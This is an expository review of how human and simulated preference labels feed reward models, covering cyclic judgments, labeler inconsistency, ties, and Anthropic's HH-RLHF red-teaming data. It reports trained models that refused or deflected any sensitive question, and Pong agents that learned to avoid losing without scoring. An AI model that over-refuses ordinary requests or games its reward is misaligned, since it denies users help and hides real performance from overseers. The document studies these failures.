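A low rate of cycles doesn't make a judge reliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge that invents a new random ranking for each run, and sticks to it throughout the run, never produces a cycle. They had three language models compare patients awaiting emergency care and households needing housing. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. The number of cycles can also exaggerate an error. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of 102 options in perfect order except for one reversed pair. If the two options are close neighbors,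 the reversal may create a single cycle, but if they are the best and the worst, it creates 100.

It is uncertain whether allowing ties reduces circular choices. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people express indifference, because when forced choices split close to 50%, small samples easily produce false majority cycles. But when Xu and colleagues let their AI judges declare ties, intransitivity increased.

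### What a reward model does with a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are those that predict the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins 60 comparisons against one rival and 40 against the other, or 100 out of 200. Only equal scores predict these totals, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, while the true probabilities would give 0.673. If the majorities were 90% instead of 60%, the scores would still be equal, so they would not distinguish these strong preferences from indifference.

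The scores are equal only because labelers compared each pair equally often. If they compare A with B 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A will beat C 53% of the time, although C wins 60% of their comparisons. Showing one pair more often has created a ranking that labelers don't hold. If nobody compares A with C, the fit to the other two pairs predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. Asking labelers to rank several outputs at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also hides circular preferences, because the comparisons from one person's ranking can never form a cycle.

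Some alternatives drop the single score. A general preference model takes both answers as input and predicts which one will win, so it can represent any cycle, but it leaves no score to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as a response to intransitivity, treats training as a game between two players. The goal is a mix of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. For the 60% cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. If C instead beats A 90% of the time and the other majorities stay at 60%, C has the most wins and the highest Bradley–Terry score. The game's solution, however, is to give B two-thirds of the time, because B usually beats C, and it isn't obvious that users would be better off with B.

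Chawla and colleagues used a mixture model that keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but has several weighted sets of scores and allows for some random choices. They tested it by hiding a fifth of the pairs and predicting the choices on those from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores. It helped most with the Moral Machine and a hard physics task, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. The choices came from language models, which judged every pair many times. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the separate sets of preferences among human labelers who differ from one another. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

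Comparing more pairs can improve a ranking without changing the statistical model. A common way to rank chatbots is to have an AI judge compare each one with the same baseline. Xu and colleagues instead compared every chatbot with every other and fitted ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small, and neither it nor the mixture model's better predictions show that training a chatbot with a model that permits cycles would improve its answers.

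## Whether labelers agree with each other and with themselves

When two labelers pick different answers, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have guessed. Asking each labeler the same question again would help tell these cases apart, but most data sets of human judgments contain no repeated questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found repeated or very similar questions in two data sets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfill various requests. Both data sets consist of ratings of single items, and PluriHarms contains no ratings of answers at all, so they give only indirect evidence about comparisons.

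### Ratings that change

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. But many of these differences are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers, and 392 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs contained prompts that the researchers considered unequally harmful. In a much larger set of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it is unclear how common inconsistency is.

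Cleaner evidence comes from people who rated the same request or answer more than once. Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts contained the same request in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same answer from the same model at least 15 points differently. One person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar ratings, so we can't tell from these cases how often people contradict themselves.

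Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent labelers from PluriHarms flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. They measured consistency differently here, by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and dividing the spread of a person's ratings within a theme by the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent. This doesn't test whether anyone changed their mind, since prompts about the same theme can differ in severity. People who rate everything in a theme near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which may be one reason the more consistent labelers gave higher harm ratings (r = −0.65).

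The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of labelers and the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average only about half as far. The researchers also simulated panels of five labelers. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Without a comparison to dropping a random half, it is hard to say how much of the flipping was due to inconsistency.

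Differences in strictness matter less for comparisons than for ratings. If a strict labeler would rate two answers 20 and 30 and a lenient one would rate them 45 and 55, both will pick the second answer. But if each considers anything below 40 unacceptable, only the strict labeler will call both answers bad. "Both bad" labels therefore depend more on strictness than choices between the two answers do, including on Chatbot Arena, where voters' standards may change over time.

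Random changes in a labeler's ratings affect comparisons, especially close ones. Suppose the rating of each answer varies independently from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the labeler picks the answer with the higher rating. The better answer would win only 59% of the time if the two were 5 points apart on average, and 92% of the time if they were 30 points apart.

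Seeing both items side by side may remove some of this noise. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated and compared Chinese paintings, with five experts judging each category. All five gave the same label in 42% of direct comparisons, but in only 29% of comparisons inferred from their ratings. The advantage may differ for AI answers, which take longer to read and often contain claims that need checking.

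### Four explanations for an unstable judgment

Ghafouri and colleagues sort judgments into four categories: no underlying opinion, an opinion formed on the spot, a flaw in the measurement, and a real preference.

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated quite weakly on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without a stable attitude, and such answers are known as non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option. A labeler who knows no chemistry might do the same when choosing between two wrong explanations of a reaction, in which case the label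 contains no information about which explanation is worse.

People also build opinions on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their reasons for a choice can change from one moment to the next. One PRISM participant rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Suppose a labeler is comparing two poor answers to a medical question, one that dodges it and one that recommends a risky dose. The labeler may pick the evasive answer just after reading the safety guidelines, but the risky one after an hour of reading evasive answers.

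Measurement faults include confusing forms, unclear instructions and careless reading. Another PRISM participant gave ratings of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words. The 47 suggests that this person hadn't read it. A labeler comparing two poor answers might pick the less harmful one when the developer wanted the more informative one. A labeler who misunderstands the instructions the same way every time will label consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labelers about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same question differently.

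A real preference stays the same when the question is repeated later or reworded. The labeler who always picks the route of length 8 over the route of length 11 has a real preference, even though both routes are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for real preferences that people haven't fully settled. Their only example is a person who rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and then 85.

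The researchers classified 25 of the 44 contradictory cases in PRISM as no opinion, 14 as opinions built on the spot, four as measurement faults and one as a real preference. These numbers depend on their judgment of the content. They assigned all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to "no opinion" because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about them, but careless use of the slider could also explain why someone gave the same greeting a 10 and a 100. The shares don't apply to labels in general because the researchers classified only contradictory ratings.

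### Is a 75% preference good enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that opinions formed on the spot can often be treated as weak preferences. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn that preference as a probability. But they argue that the percentage alone doesn't show whether the person has such an opinion, has no preference at all, or is responding to something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

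A labeler who always picks the answer on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A appears on the left 75% of the time. Showing each answer on the left equally often would bring this down to 50%. A labeler who guesses will also end up near 50% over many repeats, but not necessarily over a few. Four coin flips land on the same side at least three times in 62.5% of cases, so picking the same answer three times out of four is weak evidence of a preference. A developer with a single label can't tell whether it reflects a preference, a habit of picking one side, or a guess.

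The objection therefore holds for developers who repeat questions and vary the order and wording. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating about 5% to 8% of a labeler's items would identify the least reliable labelers and would add 5% to 10% more work. Screening people by background would not replace these repeats, since age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The researchers leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent labelers would produce better reward models.

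### Repeated comparisons

Studies that directly test whether people repeat their comparisons are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people after three days and found that they repeated 68% of their choices. It used pairs of answers selected to differ substantially, so near-identical texts can't explain the low figure. But people could also say that the answers were about the same, and switching to that option counted as a failure to repeat the choice. The figure therefore doesn't show how often people reversed their preference.

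The painting experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues were more consistent. Each judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer both times for 78% to 93% of them, depending on the expert. They had specialist training, and they waited minutes rather than days between judgments, so they may have remembered some of their choices. Between 0.1% and 4.5% of their triples were circular, meaning that an expert ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A.

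Self-consistency limits how much labelers can agree with each other. Two labelers who prefer the same behavior but each pick it only 80% of the time will agree 68% of the time, so an agreement rate of about 70% doesn't necessarily mean that labelers have different preferences.

### How often labelers agree

Recent studies report very different agreement rates. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students chose between the two short stories in each of 60 pairs, written by closely matched models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to rank long reports written by AI research tools and collected published agreement rates for similar tests. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports.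 *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites several older agreement rates.

| Outputs compared | Year | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories from closely matched models | 2026 | 51.9% |
| AI research reports on computer science | 2026 | 55.0% |
| AI research reports, Chinese and English queries | 2026 | 71.4% |
| ResearchQA answers | 2025 | 84% |
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 2025 | 68.4% |
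| OpenScholar answers | 2024 | 68% |
| Generated music | 2024 | 60% |
| InstructGPT outputs | 2022 | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 2022 | 63% |
| Text summaries | 2020 | 73–77% |

These rates are not strictly comparable. For example, the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues could rank two reports equally, and guessing among three labels can produce less than 50% agreement. None of the rates is reported separately for pairs of poor outputs and pairs of good ones. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, agreement beyond chance was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

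Broukhim and colleagues provide a clearer test of the gap's effect. For each of 100 conversations from PRISM, about nine people read and rated two responses, and about nine others heard and rated them. AI models also rated the responses, and the difference between their ratings served as an estimate of the gap. When the gap was narrowest, a single person's ratings favored the same response as the whole panel's on only 49% to 52% of prompts, compared with 76% to 78% when it was widest. Part of this difference arises because the panel's own winner is uncertain when a pair is close. The readers and the listeners favored the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, even though the words were identical. That would be expected if people form some preferences on the spot, but it could also be because the two panels consisted of different people.

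The students who compared stories agreed barely more often than chance would predict, but they weren't all guessing. One student chose the story from the newer kind of model, which is trained to reason before answering, in 80% of the 60 pairs. Random choices would produce a result that high less than once in 100,000 attempts. Another student chose it in only 37%. The two evidently had different preferences, though something as simple as a liking for short sentences could explain a preference like this.

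The researchers argue that the students weighed emotion, authenticity and other qualities differently. For six of the seven students, judgments of at least one of these qualities matched the overall choice well. But the students answered all the questions about a pair together, so an overall impression may have influenced their other answers, and no student judged a pair twice. The researchers also note that all seven students agreed on three pairs where one story was clearly better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven students choosing by coin flip would all agree on about one pair in 60.

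### Why labelers disagree

Researchers often divide disagreement into noise and signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as including lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, which a developer can try to fix, while signal comes from the personal beliefs and experiences that a task requires people to use. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the labeler, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. For example, an unclear instruction can cause systematic variation by leading two groups of people to interpret the same text in predictably different ways.

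The right remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering labelers who don't follow instructions. When the labels depend on people's unstated values, it recommends improving the instructions or the labeling categories instead. Retraining won't help if labelers disagree about whether an evasive answer is worse than a risky one. If the developer decided in advance which fault matters more, the labels would be more uniform, but they would reflect the developer's values rather than the labelers'.

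Simple error appears to explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which labelers disagreed on over 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were pure labeling errors. The rest may not all reflect differing values, because two careful people can also disagree when the answers are almost the same.

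*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separates near-identical answers from prompts with several good answers. Three people sorted 150 pairs and estimated how ten people would divide between the two answers. A reward model's predictions correlated less with these estimates when a prompt had several good answers (0.57) than when it had one (0.80). The correlation was about the same for answers that paraphrased each other as for other pairs (0.63 versus 0.64), though only 26 pairs were paraphrases. Disagreement about what makes an answer good may therefore be harder for a reward model to learn than the fact that two answers are nearly equal.

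Reading patterns may also help identify hard choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that labelers who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others (p = 0.002). The researchers take this switching as a sign of indecision. Rereading in general was more common among labelers who agreed, so extra time on a pair does not by itself mean the label is unreliable.

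Some forms let labelers declare a tie when a choice is close, but labelers differ widely in how often they do so. Among the 15 painting experts, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Some experts may instead have honestly reported ties where their colleagues guessed. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because an expert who declares a tie when the others pick a winner departs from the consensus in both cases.

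## Robot and game clips with buttons for “tie” and “can't tell”

Labelers can report a tie or say they can't tell only if the form lets them. Christiano and colleagues offered both options in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each, then pressed the left or right arrow key to pick the better clip, the up key for a tie, or the down key for "can't tell." Comparisons took three to five seconds on average.

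Many of these pairs must have shown two failures. For each robot task, 175 of the 700 labels collected were for clips of an agent that had not yet learned anything. For the Atari games, it was 500 of 5,500.

### How each answer entered the training data

The researchers stored each judgment as two target probabilities, one for each clip. A choice gave 100% to the preferred clip, and a tie gave 50% to each. They left "can't tell" judgments out of the data. If t₁ and t₂ are the two targets, the loss for one comparison is

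loss = −t₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) − t₂ log P(clip 2 preferred).

For a tie, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, and it rises to 1.20 if the model gives one clip a 90% chance. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together. A tie has the same effect as two opposite choices that each count half, so it gives the average result of many forced choices without the randomness of a single one. But a tie between two good clips has the same effect as a tie between two failures.

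The remark that ties are informative if they are not too common comes from a footnote about simulated labels. In some Atari tests, a program picked the clip with the higher game score and declared a tie when neither clip scored. The limit makes sense because ties alone can't show which behavior is better, and a reward model that gives every clip the same score fits every tie perfectly. Christiano and colleagues say that ties never made up a large majority of their data, but they don't report how often the human contractors pressed either button.

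Their assumption that 10% of answers are random changes the predicted probability to

P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

The prediction can then never go above 95%, and the loss on a single choice can never exceed 3.0. Without this limit, one slip on an obvious pair could badly distort the scores. The adjustment barely changes the prediction on a near-tie, where 55% becomes 54.5%. The researchers didn't measure how often their contractors made such mistakes.

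### Instructions for comparing two failures

The contractors' instructions explained how to judge many pairs of failures. In one task, where a pendulum should point upward, contractors could expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen" and many "can't tell" answers where it was off the screen. Two visible failures therefore counted as a tie, and "can't tell" was for missing information.

Other tasks had tie-breakers. For the one-legged Hopper, moving left was worse than not moving at all, and if two robots were roughly equal, the one with the higher center won. For the four-legged Ant, the first priority was to stand upright or, failing that, to keep the center of the body high. If neither robot was upright, the one moving faster to the right was to win. The Ant rules conflict if one fallen robot lies higher and the other slides faster, so two careful contractors could have disagreed.

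In the Atari games, contractors had to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the player had got there. If the player had died before the clip began, contractors could treat the clip as "purely average play," but a clip that showed the death was definitely bad. Contractors should therefore rate a clip of a dead player above one of a player dying.

Ranking failures seems to have helped the agents learn. On the Ant robot task, human labels worked significantly better than simulated labels based on the true reward, apparently because contractors were told to favor upright robots. In the driving game Enduro, labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. But each of these human results comes from a single run, and human labels were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones.

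When Christiano and colleagues used only simulated labels comparing clips from the start of training, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### A simulated labeler with human faults

Testing every new training method on people would be slow, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a program that imitates an imperfect labeler. The program knows the true reward of each clip and handles a pair in four steps:

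1. If even the better clip earns less than a certain threshold, it skips the pair, which then drops out of the data.
2. If the clips' rewards differ by less than a second threshold, it records a 50/50 tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip using the Bradley–Terry formula. One setting controls how random the choice is, and another can give more weight to the end of each clip.
4. It reverses the choice with a fixed probability, to imitate accidental errors.

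The first step treats a "both bad" label like a "can't tell" label. Lee and colleagues reason that a labeler who sees no desired behavior in either clip would want to mark the pair as incomparable, but the 2017 contractors would have called many such pairs ties.

In the experiments, both thresholds were 10% of the agent's average earnings per clip. If the average clip earns 15 points, the threshold is 1.5. A labeler with both rules would skip a pair worth 0 and 1, call 8 and 9 a tie, and choose between 1 and 8. When the agent improves to 40 points per clip, the threshold rises to 4. Whether a clip counts as bad therefore depends on the agent's current average. Early in training, when most clips earn little, the program still compares clips that a person might consider complete failures.

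Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, so the labeler that skipped pairs and the one that declared ties were otherwise perfect. On Quadruped, a difficult task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, both led to better agents than a labeler that always picked the better clip. Labelers that gave wrong answers often led to poor performance.

A perfect labeler may do worse because forced choices exaggerate small gaps. If one clip earns 8.1 points and the other 8.0, the label is correct, but it pushes two equal predicted scores apart as hard as a label on clips worth 8 and 0 would. Marking a tie avoids this. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that ties weren't wasted, since asking about the pairs the reward model was least sure of produced both more ties and better agents than other ways of choosing pairs.

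Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, ran the same kinds of labeler with three training methods. PEBBLE is one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues had tested, and MRN is a later variant. These are the average total rewards on Quadruped over five runs:

| Training method | Perfect forced choices | Ties as 50/50 | Low-reward pairs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 |
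| MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 |
| New method of Cheng and colleagues | 678 | 784 | 756 |

The advantage appears with two of the methods but not with MRN. PEBBLE's results with perfect choices varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 194), so some of its improvement may be due to chance.

These experiments also come close to directly comparing discarding pairs with labeling them 50/50. If rewards are never negative, two clips that both fall below the threshold must also differ by less than the threshold. So one labeler would declare a tie on every pair the other skips, and it also declares ties between good clips. Neither approach was consistently better across the four tasks. Ties did slightly better on a two-legged walking task with all three methods, and skipping did slightly better on a hammering task.

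Wrong labels did much more damage. PEBBLE's average on Quadruped fell from 292 with 10% of the labels reversed to 171 at 20% and 125 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate raised the average only to 165. The program makes these errors as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. People probably make most of theirs on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less because the clips are almost equally good. These figures may therefore overstate the harm from guessing between two similar failures.

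The program also declares ties at an exact reward threshold, while a human labeler can't see the reward. Lee and colleagues let the agents explore before labeling began, because an untrained agent's behavior is too uniform for a labeler's comparisons to convey much. Their labelers therefore probably saw fewer pairs of nearly identical failures than the 2017 contractors did.

### What discarding a pair loses

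Suppose a robot lies still in one clip, crawls in another and walks in a third, earning 0, 1 and 15 points. With a threshold of 1.5, the labeler compares walking with each of the other behaviors, and the reward model learns that walking is best. But the labeler skips the comparison between crawling and lying still, so the loss is the same whichever of them scores higher. A robot that can't walk yet needs to learn that crawling is better. The reward model might still rank the two correctly by generalizing from other clips, but no label would correct it if it didn't.

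Recording the pair as a tie would teach the model that crawling and lying still are equally good. That is reasonable for two fallen pendulums, but wrong if one failure is clearly worse. If the labeler can tell which failure is worse, only choosing the better clip records that.

Discarding pairs did little harm in the simulations, partly because the threshold was low and a bad clip could still be paired with a better one. A developer who discarded every pair that people found unacceptable could lose far more, especially early in training, when there may be few good clips to compare with the bad ones.

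Ties between failures can improve training a lot if the method uses them well. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two agents that both fail to move a ball to a target. Both earn zero, but a reward model trained in the usual way scores them differently. The researchers added a second loss, the squared difference between the scores of tied clips, and tested it with simulated labels. In the ball task, where fewer than 5% of the labels were decisive, four existing methods earned about 1 point on average without the added loss and between 165 and 718 with it. An agent trained on the true reward earned 897.

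The ties may have helped by giving all the failures similar scores, so that reaching the target stood out. A few decisive labels can apparently be enough, which qualifies the 2017 warning about too many ties. The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a hopping task that also had few decisive labels, the added loss raised the average to between 15 and 43 points, still far below the 254 reached with the true reward. On the other eight tasks, the average improvement was 27%.

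Newer robotics papers still use both conventions. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) records "no preference" as 50/50. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all the faults from Lee and colleagues to every comparison, including the rule that discards low-reward pairs, so its results can't show the effect of discarding alone. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the faults to labels on single clips, but removes labels at random. Random removal leaves the proportion of bad clips about the same, so a method that copes with it could still fail when most of the missing labels are for bad clips.

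### Tests with people

In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers themselves compared 1.5-second clips and skipped pairs they found unclear. Their instructions for a walking robot said to compare stability first, then movement, then posture. Even with these tie-breakers, they made a choice on only 53% of the pairs selected by an existing method, and those choices matched the true reward 67% of the time. With their own method, which selected pairs that should be easier to tell apart, the figures were 63% and 87%.

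Mu and colleagues also varied the gap in reward between the two clips. When the gap was larger, the human labelers skipped fewer pairs and chose more accurately. This supports the simulated labeler's rule of declaring a tie when the gap is small, but not its rule of skipping pairs with low rewards, because the researchers didn't vary the level of reward separately from the gap.

They also report that skipping close pairs makes a standard reward model worse, but the evidence for how much worse is weak. Their main results cover only two skip thresholds and include no run without skipping. Raising the threshold lowered performance on seven of nine tasks, mostly by less than the variation between runs.

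People with less experience can be much less accurate. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to help train Hopper to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The students would have had the same error rate if they had guessed at random on almost 80% of all the pairs and judged the rest correctly.

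Cheng and colleagues' method filters out labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. It still trained a robot to do consecutive backflips using 100 of the students' labels. In simulations with a different robot, the same method failed when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. This difference would be expected if the students made most of their mistakes on close pairs, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. The researchers also say that simulated errors may not match human ones.

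Some of these "errors" may be real preferences. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) let five volunteers see each clip's true reward as a guide for ambiguous pairs and told them to avoid ties. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a robot can earn a high reward while moving clumsily or indirectly. Showing the reward may reduce ties, but some labels will then reflect the displayed number rather than the labeler's opinion of the clip.

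In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people watched two videos of robots attempting the same task, picked the better one or declared a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers found that requiring an explanation made the labels more accurate. The explanations could also show whether a tie meant that both robots had succeeded or both had failed, which a 50/50 label does not record.

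## Anthropic's comparisons of harmful answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected a set of chatbot comparisons that researchers call HH-RLHF. In about half of the first batch, labelers had deliberately tried to draw out bad answers. The dataset contains no ties, whereas contractors in the 2017 robot experiments who saw two failures could call them a tie. Researchers still use HH-RLHF, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark.

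### Picking the worse answer

Labelers chatted with a model and at each turn chose one of two answers to continue the conversation with. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to say something harmful and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers reversed the red-teaming choices for training, so the answer judged less harmful became the preferred one. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones, but later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 red-teaming ones.

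Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give two reasons for asking labelers which of two answers was worse. Showing two answers doubled a labeler's chances of catching the model misbehaving, and the choices could also serve as training data. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective.

Labelers also indicated how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference. This probably removed many low-signal comparisons, but it also removed the evidence that some answers were about equally harmful. Because the rule depended only on the strength of the preference, two terrible answers stayed in the data if the labeler thought one was clearly worse.

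In the helpfulness task, Anthropic told labelers to press a button near the middle if two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful, "especially if both have serious problems." Those buttons recorded weak preferences, so the cutoff would have removed many such pairs. The helpfulness data may therefore contain fewer pairs of bad answers than labelers saw, while the red-teaming task was designed to produce such pairs.

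### Where the conversation goes next

Each choice also determined what the labeler saw next. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being harmful at the start of a conversation or after a harmless answer, and a 60% chance after a harmful one. The share of pairs in which both answers are harmful then depends on which answer the conversation continues from:

| Turn | Continuing from the worse answer | Continuing from the better answer |
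|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 29% | 12% |

By the fourth turn, pairs of two harmless answers make up 25% of the total under the first rule and 45% under the second. These rates are invented, but the first rule yields a smaller share of such pairs whenever one harmful answer makes another more likely. Discarding comparisons with weak preferences doesn't undo this effect, because the labeler has already continued from the worse answer.

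### How "less harmful" becomes "preferred"

Suppose a user wants to embarrass a colleague who gave a dull presentation. Answer A suggests a sarcastic compliment, and answer B suggests sending the same compliment to the whole office. Both answers help the user be unkind, but B is slightly worse.

If a labeler in the red-teaming task picks B as the more harmful answer and presses the button just above the weakest strength, the training data list A as preferred and B as rejected, and the conversation continues from B. If the labeler presses the weakest button instead, the pair is left out of the data.

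If 65% of labels say that B is more harmful, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score for A is 0.62 higher than the score for B. If a developer then uses these scores to train a language model that initially gives the two unkind answers equally often, with β at 0.1, the theoretical optimum is a model that picks A over B 99.8% of the time.

A better answer, C, would suggest giving the colleague honest feedback in private. The label comparing A and B is consistent with any score for C, including a score lower than those of A and B.

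### Models that learned to refuse

Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt. The trained model's harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range.

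Anthropic's researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator." But after the first turn, their labelers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer. The researchers said this data showed models what to avoid but not what to do instead, so the models never learned what a sophisticated reply would look like.

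This explanation is plausible, but Bai and colleagues didn't test it by collecting the same data in the opposite direction. The question may also have contributed. A labeler asked to pick the more harmful of a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation has little reason to choose either. The labeler would probably press the button for the weakest preference, and the researchers would discard the comparison. So although continuing from the better answer would produce more pairs of good answers, labelers would also need to say which one was better.

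Bai and colleagues recommended that labelers choose the best possible answer and that the conversation continue from it. But in early versions of the task, some labelers were confused about having to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful answer, and they often made mistakes. The researchers said the task would need clearer instructions. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training.

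Others have tried to repair the existing data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) includes experiments with HH-Golden, a version of the data that replaces the preferred answers with higher-quality ones. In the example above, this would mean replacing A with an answer like C, which widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

### The conflict with helpfulness

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and a model trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the helpfulness comparisons. This makes sense if the more harmful answer was often the one that did more of what the user asked. The low score on the harmlessness comparisons also shows that the red-teaming labels were not mostly random, since any model would score close to 50% on random labels.

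The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues believed that the conflict was real but that their way of collecting data had made it worse.

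Large reward models trained only on helpfulness data correctly predicted about 72% of the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues show accuracy on harmlessness only in graphs. Their final reward model, trained on both kinds of data, was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. The answers improved from batch to batch, and the researchers concluded that good answers are harder to tell apart. But they also note that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores and that the model had fewer such answers to learn from. The decline therefore doesn't show that higher quality by itself makes answers harder to compare.

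### Agreement about harm

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labelers on about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. The sample excluded the weakest preferences, so even labelers who reported a clear preference often disagreed with the researchers. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. The 63% combines comparisons of helpfulness and harm, so it doesn't show whether people agreed less about harm.

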